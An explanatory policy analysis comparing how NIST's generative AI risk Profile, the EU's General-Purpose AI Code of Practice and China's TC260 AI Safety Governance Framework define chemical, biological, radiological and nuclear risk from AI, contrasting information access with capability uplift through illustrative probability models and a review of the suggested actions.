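# Information access or capability uplift: how NIST, EU and Chinese AI guidance define chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk

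## What are the three documents, and what do they call the danger?

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons harm people by poison, disease, radiation or a nuclear explosion. Chemical weapons spread toxic substances such as nerve agents. Biological weapons spread bacteria, viruses or the toxins that some organisms produce. A radiological weapon, such as a "dirty bomb", scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, while a nuclear weapon releases the energy of the atomic nucleus in a blast. Officials also use "CBRN" for the materials involved and for the risks they pose, including accidents. The group sometimes includes explosives, as in the Joint Research Centre's *EU CBRNe Glossary* (2022), where the "e" stands for explosives.

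Since 2024, authorities in the United States, the European Union and China have each issued or endorsed guidance on the risk that AI could help someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The American text is the generative AI edition of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), hereafter the Profile. The European text is the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), hereafter the Code. The Chinese text is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), hereafter the Framework. All three describe the same danger, but they differ on whether the harm lies in what a person can find out or in what that person can then do.

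The question arises for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind today's chatbots, because developers train them on an enormous body of text that includes a good deal of chemistry, biology and physics. Anyone can then ask a question in plain language, get an answer fitted to it, and ask again if the answer makes no sense. In 2024 NIST noted that much of the relevant biological and chemical knowledge is already public, but worried that a language model could make it easier to analyse and pull together, "particularly by individuals without formal scientific training or expertise". NIST also worried about biological design tools, specialised systems that learn from scientific data and help to design molecules or organisms.

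NIST was fairly relaxed about the chatbots of that time. The studies it relied on had found that they gave minimal help beyond an ordinary search engine, and it noted that anyone producing a chemical or biological agent would still need expertise, materials and infrastructure. Two years later, according to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), AI developers, in reports on their models, and risk teams at the British and American government AI institutes treat a major AI-enabled biological or chemical attack as a credible concern. In China, Lu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) write that the most advanced models are changing how people obtain both technical ability and specialist knowledge. Their Tsinghua University report, *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响*, covers the misuse of AI by terrorists and other non-state groups.

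In at least one reported case, the American developer Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists who used its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). NIST had mainly been concerned with untrained individuals. The specialists Arnold and Mauroni argue in *Possible Is Not Plausible* (2026) that discussion of CBRN weapons has become fantastical and that nightmare scenarios have hijacked policy.

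### Who wrote them, for whom, and with what force

NIST, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, published the Profile in July 2024. It adapts a general framework for managing AI risk, dating from January 2023, to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. NIST staff and guest researchers (Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024) wrote it for any organisation that designs, develops, uses or evaluates AI, drawing on a public working group and several rounds of public comment. The Profile lists twelve risks, starting with CBRN, followed by a long set of suggested actions. Its use is voluntary. President Biden had ordered the work in executive order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, but this did not withdraw the Profile. The latest firm evidence of its status is from December 2025, when NIST's catalogue still listed it with no notice of withdrawal.

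The Code sets out how to comply with the EU AI Act, which requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act is vague about what this involves in practice, so independent experts drafted the Code, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the incentive is a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators will assume that a developer who follows the Code is complying with the Act. EU texts call the developer a "provider", and a provider that has signed is a "signatory".

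Few companies fall under the Safety and Security chapter, which covers CBRN. The duties it spells out apply to models presumed to pose systemic risk, which at present means models whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. CSET lists GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as examples at the time of publication. The Code remains in operation, and the European Commission and the AI Board of member states have confirmed it as an adequate way to show compliance. By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign, and it is not on the list.

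TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, prepared the Framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's chief internet regulator. It released version 1.0 on 9 September 2024 (DLA Piper, *China releases AI safety governance framework*, 2024) and version 2.0 on 15 September 2025 (SESEC, *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, 2025). The current version, 3.0, followed on 14 September 2026, at the opening of that year's national cybersecurity week. The Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a technical centre of the Cyberspace Administration took part in the drafting, along with research institutes and companies, according to the release notice from the state news agency Xinhua, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The 2025 wording still matters because commentators outside China have discussed it most closely.

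*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, concludes that version 2.0 of TC260's Framework is mainly for a domestic audience of standards bodies, ministries and AI developers. Some of these, including Alibaba and Huawei, appear in its acknowledgments. The analysis reaches this conclusion even though TC260 issues an official English translation with the Chinese, which suggests a foreign audience. Version 3.0 has separate guidelines for model developers, deployers, service operators and users. The Framework is not binding, but Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, calls it a benchmark and says that regulators may follow it when they oversee AI products (China Daily, *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary*, 2026).

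No company breaks a law merely by ignoring one of these documents, but the consequences of doing so differ between the United States, the EU and China. For an American developer, the Profile is only advice. A developer that declines to sign the Code must still meet every requirement of the AI Act and prove compliance some other way, probably at greater cost. In China, the pressure comes from what TC260 does next, because the same committee writes technical standards. Four months after version 1.0 of the Framework, it published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry the Framework out, and ten days after version 2.0 it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster than the United States does.

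### The library and the tutor

If a town library keeps a dangerous book on an open shelf, people can object to the access itself, because anyone can find and read the book. They don't have to show that a reader has ever managed to use what it contains. A tutor may work entirely from ordinary textbooks, but explains the page the pupil misread, catches the mistake in the fourth step, and gets the pupil through work the pupil would otherwise have given up. People who object to the tutor are objecting to what the pupil achieves with that help.

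Information access refers to how easily a person can obtain or assemble dangerous knowledge, whether or not it brings them closer to having a weapon. Capability uplift, or just uplift, is how much the AI increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task. Measuring it requires knowing the person's chance of success both with and without the AI. For example, if a hypothetical person would succeed 10% of the time without the AI and 30% of the time with it, the uplift is 20 percentage points.

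"Alone" also needs defining, because everyone has some help already. The baseline is the help a person is assumed to have, such as books, a search engine or other AI models, and marginal risk is the risk added beyond it. If one of two nearby libraries removes its copy of a dangerous book, it ends access on its own premises, but a determined reader can still get the book from the other. The first library's copy therefore added little marginal risk. Whether that excuses the library is disputed, and an AI developer whose rivals offer similar models faces much the same question.

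The term "barrier to entry" also appears on both sides. It means anything that keeps a would-be attacker from succeeding: knowledge, skill, materials, equipment, money or time. A book can lower the knowledge barrier, and a good tutor may also lower the skill barrier and save time, but neither provides a laboratory.

On a quick reading, the American and Chinese texts are about access to information, and the European text is about helping people cause harm. NIST defines the risk as "eased access to or synthesis of" harmful information or design capabilities. The 2025 text from China's TC260, as Sheehan and Singer quote it, warns of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The EU's Code describes the risk as enabling CBRN attacks or accidents, including by significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors.

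The three documents do not divide neatly between information access and capability uplift. NIST named its risk "CBRN Information or Capabilities", which covers both, and left open whether lack of access to information is among the barriers that actually stop attackers. TC260 also listed knowledge and capabilities together. Because ignorance is itself a barrier to entry, a model that only supplied missing facts could in principle meet the EU's description.

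The choice of definition determines what a developer must look for, test and prevent. If the danger is defined as access to information, the developer examines what the model has learned and what it can look up. The natural test is to ask it dangerous questions and record its answers, and the natural remedy is to remove the material or train the model to refuse. TC260's 2025 countermeasures, for instance, include excluding sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles from training.

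If the danger is uplift, a developer needs more than a list of forbidden facts. It has to compare people who have the model with people who do not, to see how far a particular sort of person would get on a whole task. CSET counts such "human uplift studies" among the evaluations that the Code's drafters had in mind, along with standard question sets and testers' attempts to provoke bad behaviour. A signatory sets in advance the level of risk it will accept, and if the evaluations show that the model exceeds that level, the signatory has to add safeguards or hold back the release.

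The two approaches can also lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. A model that recites a hazardous passage from a widely available textbook fails a strict access test, though it may add almost nothing to what the reader could already do. A model that contains no weapons literature would pass, but it would be more dangerous than the first if it could diagnose failed experiments well enough for a struggling amateur to succeed. The risk from trained scientists, like the users Anthropic said it had blocked, is hard to assess with either approach. They can already read the published literature, so easier access to it changes little for them, and an uplift study that recruits only beginners would not measure how much a model helps experts.

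## When does information become the ability to make a weapon?

A tester can judge information access from a model's outputs, without knowing who might ask or what that person would do next. Uplift compares a particular person's chance of completing a particular task with and without the model. If p<sub>0</sub> is the chance without the model (the baseline) and p<sub>1</sub> is the chance with it, uplift is either the difference, p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>0</sub>, or the ratio, p<sub>1</sub>/p<sub>0</sub>. A tester cannot calculate either figure from the model's answers alone, because both also depend on the person's skill and the baseline.

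Measuring uplift by difference or by ratio can rank the same groups in opposite orders. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, imagines a future AI system that coaches people through laboratory work. With this coaching, the share of people able to make a known virus rises from about 20% to 40% among laboratory-trained biology PhDs, and from about 1% to 11% among people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. The PhDs gain more by difference (20 percentage points against 10), but the graduates gain more by ratio (elevenfold against twofold). Righetti estimates that there are about 20 million graduates who could afford the equipment and 150,000 PhDs, so the coaching would create about 2 million newly capable graduates and only 30,000 newly capable PhDs. Almost none of them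 would want to hurt anyone, and the percentages are assumptions and estimates, but the example shows why a developer has to say which measure it is using.

Some researchers use "uplift" in other senses. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND applies the word to any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI institute ties it to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for improvements from one version of a model to the next, with no human involved.

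The word "uplift" also suggests improvement, but the difference between p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>0</sub> can be negative. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a professor at George Mason University who has collected oral histories of Cold War bioweapons programmes, points out in *Bio hazards* that people who need a model's help won't know when its advice is bad. If the advice is bad enough, p<sub>1</sub> falls below p<sub>0</sub>.

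### A chain of five stages

Suppose an attacker has to find the necessary facts, turn them into a workable plan, acquire materials and equipment, do the practical work, and use the weapon. The numbers in the table are invented and are based on the assumption that the stages are independent, meaning that success at one does not change the odds at another. The chance of completing all five is therefore the product of the chances of completing each one.

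| Stage | Without the model | With perfect information | With practical coaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Planning | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Acquisition | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Practical work | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Use | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| All five stages | 0.0008 | 0.001 | 0.0024 |
| Ratio p<sub>1</sub>/p<sub>0</sub> | – | 1.25 | 3 |

Without a model, the attacker succeeds 8 times in 10,000. A model that supplies every missing fact raises this to 10 in 10,000. A model that adds no facts but triples the chance that the practical work succeeds raises it to 24 in 10,000, even though the practical work still fails 85% of the time.

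This is because the probability of getting through a stage can't exceed 1. If the attacker already gets through a stage with probability q, perfecting that stage multiplies the overall chance of success by at most 1/q. That limit is 1/0.8, or 1.25, for information and 1/0.05, or 20, for practical work. A test of information access would therefore cover the stage where this attacker has the least to gain.

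Improvements at separate stages also multiply. A model that did both jobs would raise the chance to 0.003, which is 3.75 times the baseline. That adds 22 successes in 10,000, compared with 2 and 16 for the two improvements separately. Righetti makes the same point about layers of defence: removing one matters less while the others are strong, and removing several has a multiplicative effect.

The result depends heavily on the 0.8. If we swap two of the invented numbers, the attacker has a 0.05 chance of finding the right information and a 0.8 chance of managing the practical work. The overall chance is still 0.0008, but perfect information now raises it twentyfold, to 0.016, while the best possible coaching raises it by only a quarter. For an attacker like that, access and uplift are nearly the same, and a developer could remove most of the danger by keeping the information out of reach.

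*Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (2024) describes a biological attack as six steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. Its illustrative ratings give a high chance of success to the first three steps, which include obtaining biological data, and a low chance to creating and testing the agent. It says chatbots probably raise the risk somewhat by making online information easier to find, but nobody knew by how much, which limits what a risk manager can do about it. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) call the worry that chatbots give attackers easier access to information the "information access threat model". They object that getting information is usually only an early stage of an attack, and at the time they knew of no experiment linking access through a chatbot to success at the later stages.

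*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced a set of test questions about hazardous knowledge, responds to the objection that materials and equipment are the real bottleneck. It argues that some knowledge helps people overcome those obstacles, and that laboratory automation and outsourcing may reduce them anyway. If so, the stages depend on one another, which the table does not show.

### What changes when the stages are linked

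Perfect information could also make the attacker somewhat better at every other stage before the weapon is used. If planning rises from 0.5 to 0.6, acquisition from 0.2 to 0.3 and practical work from 0.05 to 0.1, the overall chance becomes 0.0036, which is 4.5 times the original and higher than with coaching. These numbers are also invented, but the improvements at the other stages are modest and still enough to reverse the ranking.

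The stages are also linked because attackers differ in skill, so multiplying the average chances of passing each stage underestimates how often someone completes them all. Suppose half of all attackers are competent and have a 0.9 chance of passing each of two stages, while the other half are incompetent and have a 0.1 chance at each. The average chance at each stage is 0.5, and multiplying the averages gives 0.25. The true figure is 0.41, because nearly everyone who passes the first stage is competent and will probably pass the second.

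Persistence is one such difference. In Righetti's model, people who keep trying are more likely to succeed both in the laboratory and in the operation around it, but roughly half of would-be attackers are estimated to drop out with each doubling of time. Of those who put in one month, about 32% would last three months and 8% a year. An AI coach that helped only after a year of practice would therefore benefit very few of them. One that helped people succeed early, or just kept a discouraged person going, could raise the odds at several stages, and an examiner checking its answers for dangerous facts might find none.

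The number of steps matters as well. *Who Should We Fear More*, a simple mathematical model of such chains, implies that a powerful actor is the most likely perpetrator of a biological attack, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of necessary steps falls, however, weak actors quickly become the more likely perpetrators. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one strong actor has a 0.9 chance of succeeding at each step and ten weak actors have a 0.5 chance each. Over five steps, the expected number of successes is 0.59 for the strong actor and 0.31 for the ten weak ones combined. Over two steps, the figures are 0.81 and 2.5. An AI system that made a step unnecessary, say by running a laboratory robot, would shift the danger towards amateurs more than one that slightly improved everyone's odds.

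### Public facts and useful help

Examples of access without uplift, such as the textbook passage, are common. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* points out that published instructions for most of the relevant laboratory techniques have been available for decades. Language models have mainly made them quicker to find.

An early classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) shows how easily people can mistake access for uplift. For *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) gave three small groups of students without scientific training an hour with several chatbots. The chatbots named possible pandemic agents and directed the students to published methods. Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would make such agents widely accessible, even to people with little laboratory training. But,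 as Peppin and colleagues objected, no comparison group looked for the same material without a chatbot. The exercise therefore gave no estimate of p<sub>0</sub>, and it gave none of p<sub>1</sub> because nobody tried to carry anything out. The chatbots also left out an essential requirement for one of the agents, which the researchers noticed but an untrained attacker might have missed.

Public facts can still be harmful. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The information does not have to be secret. A "data hazard" comes from specifics, such as a blueprint, and an "idea hazard" comes from a general idea that a capable person could work out alone. An "attention hazard" arises when someone singles out an especially potent possibility, even if it is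 already in the open literature. Bostrom argues that because there are countless ways to do harm, an adversary faces "a vast search task", and anyone who narrows the search helps them. In terms of the five stages, a chatbot that picked the most promising of a hundred published ideas would improve the planning without adding any new facts.

The same goes for troubleshooting a failed experiment, or judging which of several conflicting public claims is right. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, notes that a language model, unlike a search engine, can combine many sources, explain the result to a non-expert and bring up things the user didn't know to ask about. Sandbrink's examples include Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s. Its lead scientist had a PhD in virology and access to relevant written protocols,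 yet the cult's attempt to weaponise anthrax failed. Sandbrink suggests that tailored instructions and troubleshooting might have changed that. With another agent, the same scientist may simply have lacked knowledge that a chatbot could have supplied in a sentence. The cult may therefore have lacked information for one weapon and practical help for another.

Officials who control exports of missile technology already make a similar distinction. Montiel (2025), in *Intangible Threats*, explains that they divide transfers of knowledge into "technical data", such as blueprints, formulae and manuals, and "technical assistance", which covers instruction, skills, training and consulting. Weapons programmes used to get manuals and consultants by separate routes. A chatbot can provide some data and some assistance in the same conversation, and the assistance is harder to recognise because each answer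 may be an ordinary piece of advice.

### Know-how that nobody wrote down

The main argument against treating information as the bottleneck is that weapons work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions convey badly. A baker can read that dough should be kneaded until it is ready, but recognising when it is ready takes practice. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, the subject of Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, draws on past weapons programmes in which even well-resourced states ran into practical difficulties and failures. Sandbrink writes that the need to coordinate large teams in secret also held back the Soviet and Iraqi programmes. If tacit knowledge is the real obstacle, an attacker remains unlikely to succeed in practical work, however many documents they have.

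An AI assistant would probably not affect all kinds of tacit knowledge equally. Sandbrink expects assistants to leave "somatic" knowledge, which is muscle memory such as how to handle a pipette, largely unaffected until laboratory robots take over the handling. "Weak" tacit knowledge consists of small adjustments that practitioners could put into words but rarely document, and "communal" knowledge is spread across specialists in different fields. An assistant that is trained on many disciplines and can tailor its instructions might lower the barriers that both of these create.

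Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments have overrated tacit knowledge. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and they list elements of success in technical projects that a model can describe in words. They also questioned three models from 2024 about a virological procedure and judged the guidance accurate.

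The Norwegian case shows that written material is sometimes enough, at least for explosives. But estimating p<sub>0</sub> also requires knowing how many others tried and failed, which the case doesn't show. Accurate guidance is an output, so it shows that people had access to coaching, but not how much further a novice (someone without training in the relevant science) would have got by following it.

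Evidence from outside the weapons field suggests that at least some tacit knowledge can be written down. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) shows that a model can study experts' decisions, find patterns that the experts have trouble putting into words, and turn them into steps for novices. This applies more to judgement than to manual skill. In biology, Zhang, Knight and colleagues found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) that novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, though on computer-based problems and not at a laboratory bench.

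Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) set out to measure hands-on skill in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. They use the term "real uplift" only for a gain that lets an untrained person competently carry out a complex technical task, as opposed to describing one. Like Sandbrink, who had expected images and video to make AI assistants better laboratory coaches, they first thought that beginners would respond better to video and audio than to text. In early trials at Los Alamos National Laboratory, volunteers found the video and audio version of ChatGPT distracting and mostly went back to text. It also kept telling them to press a red button on equipment that had none. A newer text-based model seemed to fix this error, although users complained that its long answers slowed them down. Those models are now well out of date, so the red button error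 is weak evidence about what a current model could teach through a camera. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) still lists tacit knowledge among the reasons why uplift in biology is hard to quantify.

### Chatbots and biological design tools

Risk depends on how much harm a successful attack would cause as well as on its chance of success, the only factor discussed so far. Sandbrink distinguishes chatbots from biological design tools, the specialised systems that NIST also worried about, on this basis. Chatbots mainly make existing capabilities available to more people, while design tools mainly increase the maximum possible harm, because they could help an already sophisticated group create something worse than it could have made before. More recent work also uses the broader term "biological AI models", which *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* defines as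 models trained on, or able to manipulate, substantial quantities of biological data.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an expert group has a 0.3 chance of success with or without a design tool, but the tool makes the resulting weapon ten times as deadly. The ratio p<sub>1</sub>/p<sub>0</sub> is 1, so by that measure the tool provides no uplift, even though it makes the expected number of deaths ten times higher. The ratio reflects this increase only if the task is defined specifically enough, for instance as "make a weapon of at least this severity" instead of "make a weapon".

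It is less certain that design tools make more dangerous weapons possible. In 2023, Sandbrink called most of the risks speculative. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* found no reason to think that an AI tool would produce a design that conventional engineering could not reach with enough rounds of trial and error. On that view, the tool would save an attacker time and money by reducing the number of rounds, which is the ordinary kind of uplift. The paper also treats severity and probability as linked, since a more dangerous agent may be harder to obtain.

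The two kinds of system can work together. If a chatbot lets people operate a design tool in plain language and then helps them turn the design into a physical agent, more people could cause the more severe harm that the tool makes possible. Testing each system separately could miss this, because a novice given only the design tool might be unable to use it and so show no uplift. A list of forbidden facts could miss it too, because the list can't include a molecule that nobody has designed yet.

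## How does NIST define the danger, and what does it suggest developers do?

The wording behind NIST's definition went through three versions in nine months, and the first was the closest to capability uplift. It came from President Biden's executive order 14110 of October 2023, which defined a "dual-use foundation model". Foundation models are large general-purpose models that developers train on broad data and others can adapt to many uses. The order called one "dual-use" if it performed very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. Its first example, as the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) quotes it, was a model that posed such a risk by "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons.

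That sentence has most of what an uplift test needs. It specifies non-experts, covers the whole path from design to use, and counts only a substantial change. A model that refuses every dangerous request is still dual-use if it has the underlying ability, whereas someone worried only about access would be satisfied by a reliable refusal. But the order didn't specify the baseline for judging whether a model lowers the barrier, which could be a library, a search engine or last year's chatbot.

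NIST released its draft of the Profile on 29 April 2024, with the risk now called "CBRN Information". The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NIST AI 6001 RFC*, a public comment from June 2024, quotes the draft's definition of the risk as lowered barriers to entry, or eased access to "materially nefarious information", related to CBRN weapons or other dangerous biological materials. The final Profile in July removed lowered barriers to entry from the definition, kept eased access, and added design capabilities.

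| | Executive order, October 2023 | Draft Profile, April 2024 | Final Profile, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | A lower "barrier of entry" | Lower barriers to entry, or easier access | Easier access or synthesis |
| Access or entry to what | Designing, making, acquiring or using a weapon | "Materially nefarious information" | The same information, or design capabilities |
| For whom | Non-experts | Not stated | Not stated |
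| By how much | "Substantially" | Not stated | Not stated |

"Synthesis" here means combining information from several sources into one answer, as a chatbot does, not making a chemical. The addition matters because it covers a model that reveals nothing secret but, unlike a library, assembles scattered public facts into something more useful.

The draft did not make clear whether it meant barriers to making a weapon or just barriers to getting the information, though the name "CBRN Information" favoured the second reading. NIST removed the ambiguity by deleting the phrase. In the same list of twelve risks, it still describes the cybersecurity risk as "lowered barriers for offensive cyber capabilities". Its one-sentence definition of the cybersecurity risk is therefore about what people can do, whereas its definition of the weapons risk is mainly about what they can obtain.

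NIST kept the phrase "materially nefarious" from the draft and defines neither word. "Materially" could mean that the information would make a real difference to an attacker's chances, in which case the phrase contains a small uplift test, or it could just mean "seriously", in which case the phrase covers any sufficiently alarming document, even one widely available in university libraries.

### The objection from Johns Hopkins

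The Johns Hopkins center, which has worked on biosecurity for 25 years, told NIST that the term "CBRN Information" was both too broad and too narrow. It was too broad because much information about dangerous organisms doesn't meaningfully increase anyone's ability to cause harm, such as general information about the anthrax bacterium, which is a known weapon but also occurs naturally. The center said "dangerous biological materials" was also too broad, since it could include a laboratory reagent that gives one person a severe allergic reaction.

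The center thought NIST's definition was too narrow because some of the most worrying uses of AI give the user no information. If a robotic laboratory could make a pathogen from scratch on its own, its operator might obtain the pathogen without learning anything. The center also asked whether a model could tutor a novice through "all the complexities of doing actual biology", which it considered a broader matter than access to information. It thought NIST had based the category on chatbots and so missed systems that design molecules or run experiments.

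The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security proposed "CBRN Capabilities" instead, meaning AI capabilities that could enable society-wide harm. These would include making information easier to access, but also providing access to hands-on expertise, raising the maximum possible harm, and connecting general-purpose models to specialised tools or automated laboratory equipment. Because developers have limited resources for assessing risk, the center wanted them to start with the worst cases, such as a model that made it much easier to bring back an extinct virus capable of starting a pandemic.

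It also asked NIST to separate the four kinds of weapon, since different measures help against each. Biological design tools were advancing quickly, with no comparable progress in radiological or nuclear tools.

NIST partly granted the first request. The final name, "CBRN Information or Capabilities", adds the center's preferred word, "capabilities", but keeps "information", which the center wanted to replace. The definition refers only to *design* capabilities, so the robotic laboratory still fits badly, because making a known pathogen needn't involve designing anything. NIST kept all four kinds of weapon in one category. Other people also commented on the draft, so the change can't be attributed to the center alone.

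NIST expressed less concern about design tools in its final text than in its draft. In the April draft, it wrote that AI might work out how to create new biological hazards or chemical weapons, and that such abilities "should be carefully monitored". In the July final text, it wrote that monitoring would enhance "ongoing assessments of this risk".

### An access definition with an uplift question inside it

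The Profile gives each risk a one-sentence definition and then a short discussion. The CBRN discussion in section 2.1 is broader than the definition. It covers access to the weapons themselves as well as to knowledge, materials, tools and technologies. Like the executive order, it also lists what an attacker might do, from design through development and production to use, but it does not mention non-experts.

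NIST defines the risk as easier access but, a page later, leaves open whether easier access makes much difference. After reviewing the evidence of the time, it writes that the effect of generative AI on chemical and biological misuse will depend on what the key barriers are, "e.g., whether information access is one such barrier", and on how well AI helps people get past them. In the five-stage chain from the previous section, the question is whether finding the information is a stage that most attackers would pass without AI or the one where most of them fail.

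This is hard to reconcile with NIST's general definition of risk, given at the start of the same chapter, as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. Easier access to a document is neither a likelihood nor a consequence. To treat it as a risk under that definition, someone has to estimate how much the access changes the chance of an attack, which is an estimate of uplift. In a footnote about bias, NIST writes that the notion of harm "presumes some baseline scenario" that the AI makes worse, but it never applies this principle to weapons.

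A second tension concerns timing. NIST says the Profile concentrates on risks with an existing evidence base and leaves out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. But its discussion of CBRN begins "In the future", and the evidence it cites, mainly studies by RAND and OpenAI, had found little effect. Applied strictly, NIST's rule might have excluded this risk. NIST probably thought the possible consequences were too serious to leave out, but it doesn't explain the exception.

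NIST's discussion hardly covers radiological and nuclear weapons. The studies, barriers and design tools it includes are all chemical or biological. Beyond naming the category, it gives developers little information about how a chatbot might matter to someone with stolen radioactive material. The obstacle in such cases is presumably obtaining the material more than learning the facts.

### The 31 suggested actions

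The rest of the Profile is mostly tables of suggested actions. NIST sorts them under the four functions of its general risk framework: Govern (policies and responsibilities), Map (understanding the context and the risks), Measure (testing) and Manage (acting on the results). Each action is tagged with the risks it addresses, and 31 have the CBRN tag: 13 under Govern, 4 under Map, 9 under Measure and 5 under Manage. These are the most directly relevant to weapons.

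| Action | What NIST suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| GV-1.3-002 | Set minimum thresholds for "go/no-go" decisions on release | The thresholds, and what they measure |
| GV-1.3-003 | Write a test plan and a response policy before developing "highly capable models" | Which models are highly capable, and which results call for a response |
| GV-1.3-007 | Plan how to halt a system that poses "unacceptable negative risk" | Who decides, and at what level of risk |
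| GV-2.1-004 | Involve national security professionals if a system may raise national security risks | Who judges that it may |
| GV-3.2-001 | Back up oversight with independent evaluations, in proportion to the risks | How independent the evaluators must be |
| MP-4.1-005 | Set data policies that consider the disclosure of "inappropriate CBRN information" | Which information is inappropriate |
| MS-2.6-002 | Assess the level of CBRN information in the training data | What level is too high |
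| MS-2.6-006 | Check that the system properly handles queries that may lead to weapons creation | What proper handling is |
| MG-3.1-004 | Make a reasonable effort to find CBRN information in the training data, and delete it "where appropriate" | When removal is appropriate |
| MG-4.1-002 | Monitor for CBRN risks after release | What to look for |

The other 21 actions are more general. Under Govern, NIST suggests that organisations evaluate "risk-relevant capabilities" before and after release, consider possible malicious use when sorting systems into risk tiers, and reconsider how much risk they tolerate. It also suggests that they publish acceptable-use policies, ask outside groups which uses are unacceptable, model likely threats, standardise how they measure risk, and protect whistleblowers. The remaining Map actions are to document foreseeable illegal uses, reassess risks when a model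 moves into a new field, and decide where public feedback is most needed.

Four of the nine Measure actions are about organising structured feedback, which for NIST includes red-teaming (having testers attack a system to find its weaknesses). The others include trying new ways to measure CBRN risk and checking regularly whether people can get around the safeguards. Under Manage, NIST suggests comparing outputs with the organisation's risk tolerance, checking them for CBRN content, and retraining or retiring models that go outside the limits.

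Six of the 31 suggested actions concern material that goes into the model or comes out of it: three on training data, two on reviewing outputs, and one on handling queries. These follow from a definition based on access. Three others, on capability evaluation, the test plan and release thresholds, concern what the model can do. The remaining 22 fit either definition equally well. None of the 31 involves comparing people who have the model with people who don't, so a developer could follow the whole list without measuring uplift.

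The draft focused more on information than the final version does. Four of its actions concerned training data, including one to set policies ensuring that such data contained no CBRN information. The Johns Hopkins center objected that these actions dealt only with the stage before training and ignored release and everything after it. The final version drops the blanket exclusion, and its strongest remaining wording is the instruction to remove CBRN information "where appropriate".

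Some of the vagueness is deliberate. The Profile is for all organisations that use generative AI, including a hospital with an appointments chatbot, and a single numerical threshold wouldn't suit them all. NIST also says that not every action is relevant to everyone. The working group behind the Profile concentrated on four subjects (governance, testing before release, incident disclosure, and tracing where content comes from), which may be why the Profile has many suggestions about tracing synthetic images and few specific to weapons.

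But some of the gaps would trouble even a conscientious developer. NIST suggests "minimum thresholds for performance" for both accuracy and weapons risks. A minimum makes sense for accuracy, because a model has to be good enough to release. With weapons, the worry is that the model performs too well, so the useful limit is a maximum on dangerous ability or a minimum on the strength of the safeguards. The test plan is also meant to check "whether the model may misuse CBRN information or capabilities". Read literally, this tests for a model that pursues weapons by itself. Elsewhere, NIST classes CBRN as a risk of misuse by humans, which would need different tests.

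Independent evaluation should be in proportion to "the identified risks". A developer that has barely looked for risks could therefore justify a lighter outside evaluation than one that has looked hard and found a serious risk.

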